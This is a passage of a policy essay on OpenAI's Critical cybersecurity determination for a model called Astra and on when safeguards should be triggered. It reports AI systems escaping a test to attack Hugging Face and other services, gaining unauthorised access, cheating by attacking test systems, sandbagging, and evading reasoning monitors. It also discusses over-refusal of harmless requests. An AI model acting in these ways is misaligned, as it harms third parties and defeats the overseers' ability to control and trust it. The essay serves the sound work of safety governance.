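| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" Critical | Paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Astra may meet Critical | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and said it would revise its framework |
| 28 August | No new finding | Restarted a large training run |
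| 1 September | Astra meets Critical | Judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Unchanged | Released the model |

The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls it the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The finding about Astra was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI says the pause followed the Hugging Face incident and that it used the time to isolate its training systems and expand monitoring. It had stopped some research runs immediately after the incident, before it announced any doubt about Astra's level.

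The run that restarted on 28 August was meant for future versions of Astra, so for four days OpenAI was training them while Astra's own level was still officially undecided.

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Its August halt was narrower, since smaller training runs and tests continued. Whether that broke the rule depends on what a level means. If the halt is due only once OpenAI has found that a model is Critical, it was due on 1 September, when OpenAI could say that it had specified the safeguards. If it is due as soon as OpenAI can't rule Critical out, it was due on 7 August, when the company was still tightening its controls. OpenAI also benefits from the word "specified", because a company can specify a safeguard well before it works.

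On any reading, OpenAI was wrong in expecting to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August the update was still a plan, and the September system card applies the 2025 definition unchanged. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had warned that the company hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

### How OpenAI made the determination

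Automated scores were only partly conclusive. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test based on known software flaws. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because Astra could have learned about those flaws in training. OpenAI built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported.

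The most direct evidence came from trials on real software. OpenAI's experts monitored the trials for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to give the model ideas. Astra compromised a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts discovered that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to compromise that version. It compromised an operating system in less than 12 hours.

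Irregular's results were less one-sided. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's main set, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The first of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and two pieces of software don't meet that requirement. A company that wanted to say the threshold had not been reached could have cited this evidence. But OpenAI treats its tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, so it was reasonable to treat the threshold as reached despite the doubt.

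The same card uses different standards for the other two categories. In biology, Astra beat OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of the four tests for High, but two of those tests may have become too easy to be useful. OpenAI therefore treats the model as High as a precaution, although it writes in its summary that Astra "reaches" that level. Astra did not pass the threshold on any of the four current biology tests for Critical. OpenAI calls those thresholds preliminary and set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

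OpenAI placed Astra below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. One test used 41 real faults that OpenAI's researchers had spent hours or days fixing in research experiments, and Astra scored 78%. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, couldn't tell what result would have required a response.

A finding of "not reached" also depends on the assumption that the model tried. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, the company's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance. The experiment is not evidence that Astra held back in the real tests, but it makes a low score a weaker reason to delay safeguards.

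### OpenAI's case for release, and its critics

OpenAI had to guard against people misusing Astra and against Astra attacking something without being asked. On misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private testing firms found no bypass of the safeguards that OpenAI's criteria would classify as serious. OpenAI also reserved the most advanced cyber uses for vetted customers.

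The company based a test of unauthorised action on the July incident. It gave models very hard tasks, on which they could cheat by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. The company backs up the training with a monitoring system that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

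OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a weakness in that last layer among the most important facts about the launch. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling the reasoning that the monitors read, and it can sometimes evade the monitors when OpenAI tells it to.

Mowshowitz accepts the Critical finding and agrees that Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in everyday use. A fall of half to three quarters would have reassured him, but the sudden drop to zero makes him suspect that Astra recognised the test. He reports Isaac King's objection that he would have read any number as bad news, which he denies. His suspicion is hard to check, because a well-behaved model and one that recognised the test would both score zero. The result probably deserves less weight than either side gives it.

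Mowshowitz also complains about timing. Days after the release, OpenAI disclosed that a new internal model, in training since 28 August, had already shown "unprecedented performance" on its benchmarks. He argues that if a week of training is enough to overtake Astra, pauses of a few weeks won't mean much. The August pause did leave OpenAI with stricter security for later runs. But no one could use the September determination about Astra to work out which safeguards its successor already needed.

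### Training, internal use and release

Withholding a release still works as a safeguard if a developer discovers late that a model has crossed a threshold, but training and internal use may have been going on for weeks by the time anyone tests the finished model.

Hugging Face was attacked from inside a test, by a system OpenAI had not released. In Constantin's account, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI had been concentrating its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. Any company that monitors only some of its runs is making a forecast about the rest, whether or not its framework mentions forecasts. (Anthropic has had the same trouble. It said in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during badly configured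 tests.)

OpenAI's framework sets separate deadlines. At the High threshold, security controls are due during development and protections against misuse are due before release. In cybersecurity, safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour are also due at High before large-scale internal use. At the Critical threshold, safeguards are due during development. But OpenAI runs its standard tests "prior to deployment", and it tests an unfinished model under the framework only if its forecasts justify doing so. The deadlines that fall during development therefore depend on a prediction.

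The deadline for internal use had already caused a dispute by February, when Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, was accusing OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments over GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Nolan, the dispute was about the safeguards against misbehaviour. OpenAI replied that these were required only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, which this one had not been shown to do. The framework gives some support to both sides, since it lists the safeguards without that condition but mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk. Five months later, OpenAI had models that reportedly worked on their own for days. If a safeguard is required only once a second ability appears, developers need to forecast that ability as well.

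OpenAI would have acted on Astra at very different times depending on which of the four claims it followed. The dates below are the earliest that the public record supports, but OpenAI may have had private evidence sooner.

| What a level means | What would have triggered action | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What this model did in the tests | The finding of 1 September | 2 days |
| 2. What a capable attacker could get from it today | The doubt announced on 7 August | 27 days |
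| 3. What it will do with better tools | Test results just below Critical, from an earlier version of Astra | Unknown, but more than 27 days |
| 4. What the next model will do | The July incident, at the latest | About six weeks |

A company that acted only on claim 1 could still have protected the public by delaying the release, but it would have had no safeguards in place during the weeks of internal work. Acting on claim 2 led to the controls of 7 August. But by OpenAI's account, it began securing its training systems when the incident happened, and the large run didn't restart until about five weeks after the company disclosed the incident. Those five weeks are a rough measure of the lead time for this kind of security. They are longer than the 27 days available under claim 2, and OpenAI made up the difference by stopping work.

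Only claim 4 could have protected the July tests, and it would have had to rest on evidence available before July. OpenAI seems to be taking this approach in biology. It has found that Astra is not Critical there, but it is already developing four threat scenarios for that level. It has also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders on which abilities to watch for and which safeguards to consider.

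### How likely is likely enough

Under the precautionary view's insurance rule, a company applies safeguards when the probability that the model has the capability (p) exceeds the cost of the safeguards divided by the expected harm they would avert (C/H). If the threshold is read as a forecast, p must also include the chance that the capability will emerge before the next review.

If C is $20 million and H is $1 billion (both invented figures), the company should act at any probability above 2%. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous today. If it counts only present ability, it waits. If it also counts a 3% chance that better tools will make a safe model dangerous before the next review, the combined probability is about 4%, and it should act. Adding a 10% chance that the next model will cross the threshold before that review brings the total to almost 14%.

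A 2% trigger is very sensitive when forecasts are poor. In the earlier example, where the threshold was 60 and forecast errors had a standard deviation of 10 points, a model with a forecast score of only about 39 has a 2% chance of crossing. With a standard deviation of 20 points, that score falls to 19. A company with errors that large would put safeguards in place for almost every new model.

The rule compares acting now with acting later, so H should include only the harm that could happen in between. Suppose that an unprotected dangerous model causes an expected $200 million of harm a month. If reviews are three months apart and safeguards take two months to build, a model that crosses the threshold just after a review is unprotected for five months, which gives the $1 billion. With monthly reviews, the unprotected period falls to three months and H to $600 million, and the trigger rises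 to 3.3%. A company can also remove the two months of building time from that period by stopping all work on the model until the safeguards are ready, but this delays the model.

A company can use different triggers for building a safeguard and switching it on. Most of the building work will be needed eventually, so doing it early might add only $2 million to the cost, and it removes two months of lead time, worth $400 million. Starting early is therefore worthwhile at a probability of 0.5%. Switching the safeguard on can wait for stronger evidence, because users aren't affected until then. OpenAI's rule about starting work when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold separates the two steps, but "likely" is a far higher bar than 0.5%.

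### Why H is so uncertain

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate H. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at roughly $100 billion in losses. If safeguards avert a 1% chance of a loss that size, H is $1 billion. If the true chance is 0.1%, H is $100 million and the trigger is 20%. If it is 10%, H is $10 billion and the trigger is 0.2%. Sensible people could disagree by that much about how many attackers would try, how many would succeed, and how well the safeguards would hold.

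H also depends on other companies. If a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model without protection, a company averts less harm by protecting its own. OpenAI's framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in that situation, provided that it rigorously confirms the facts, publicly admits the change, doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor. The logic is sound, but two companies that each consider the other careless could both use it to justify lowering their safeguards.

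C is easier to estimate, but it can change. At a probability of exactly 2%, a company that follows the rule will, on average, start safeguards early 49 times out of 50 when they weren't needed. It still breaks even, because fifty early starts at $20 million each cost $1 billion and avert one harm of that size. But it loses money if each false alarm makes the next one more expensive. Customers may leave after the third unexplained slowdown, and researchers who have seen several runs stopped for nothing will push harder to keep the next one going. If that raised C to $60 million, the trigger would rise to 6%. A company can limit the damage by being open about the odds, since one false alarm doesn't show that a 2% estimate was wrong.

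### What early safeguards cost

OpenAI has published more about these costs than most companies. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing used for the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model rather than updating its weights. If half of a company's computing were monitored inference, the monitoring would add about 10% to its total computing, so Constantin overstates the overhead in calling it "a fifth of the machine". The monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't give a total.

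Safeguards also hinder legitimate users. SecureBio, a non-profit research group, tested Astra's biology safeguards and found that they refused 82.9% of the requests they were supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. In cybersecurity, defenders often need to show that a flaw can be exploited before they decide what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its standard safeguards, compared with 92% for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected the launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wants, including for some long-running work with no obvious connection to security.

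The Daybreak figures suggest that much of C comes from not knowing who is asking. But vetting takes time to set up, and a defender who hasn't been vetted yet gets the 2.4% version. This is another reason for a company to start building before it is sure it needs to.

Late safeguards also cost money. Experts told Forlini that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the July incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. This estimate excludes the harm to Hugging Face and the four other services the models got into, and the research that then had to stop. It is in the same range as the invented $20 million, even though the incident fell far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

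### Waiting by default

A company could also avoid the argument about levels by waiting a fixed time after every major advance. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that AI companies should slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". In November, his sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation that would include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much stronger model to help build the next. According to Michael Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is voluntarily starting with 14 days and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour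 that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

A fixed wait can begin without a forecast, and nobody is embarrassed if the model turns out to be harmless. But the company has to wait every time, however low the risk. If the chance that a new model is dangerous nearly always exceeds the trigger, as the forecast errors above suggest it might, little of that waiting is wasted.

The length of the wait matters, though, because OpenAI needed about five weeks to restart its largest run under new security rules, which a wait of 60 to 90 days would have covered but 14 days would not. Amodei's wait also applies only to using a model to build its successor. It wouldn't have prevented the July incident, which happened during testing, and companies would presumably be testing while they wait. It doesn't help with theft either. If the safeguards still aren't ready on day 90, someone has to decide whether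 the model is dangerous enough to keep waiting, which requires either a capability threshold or a written argument about the risk.
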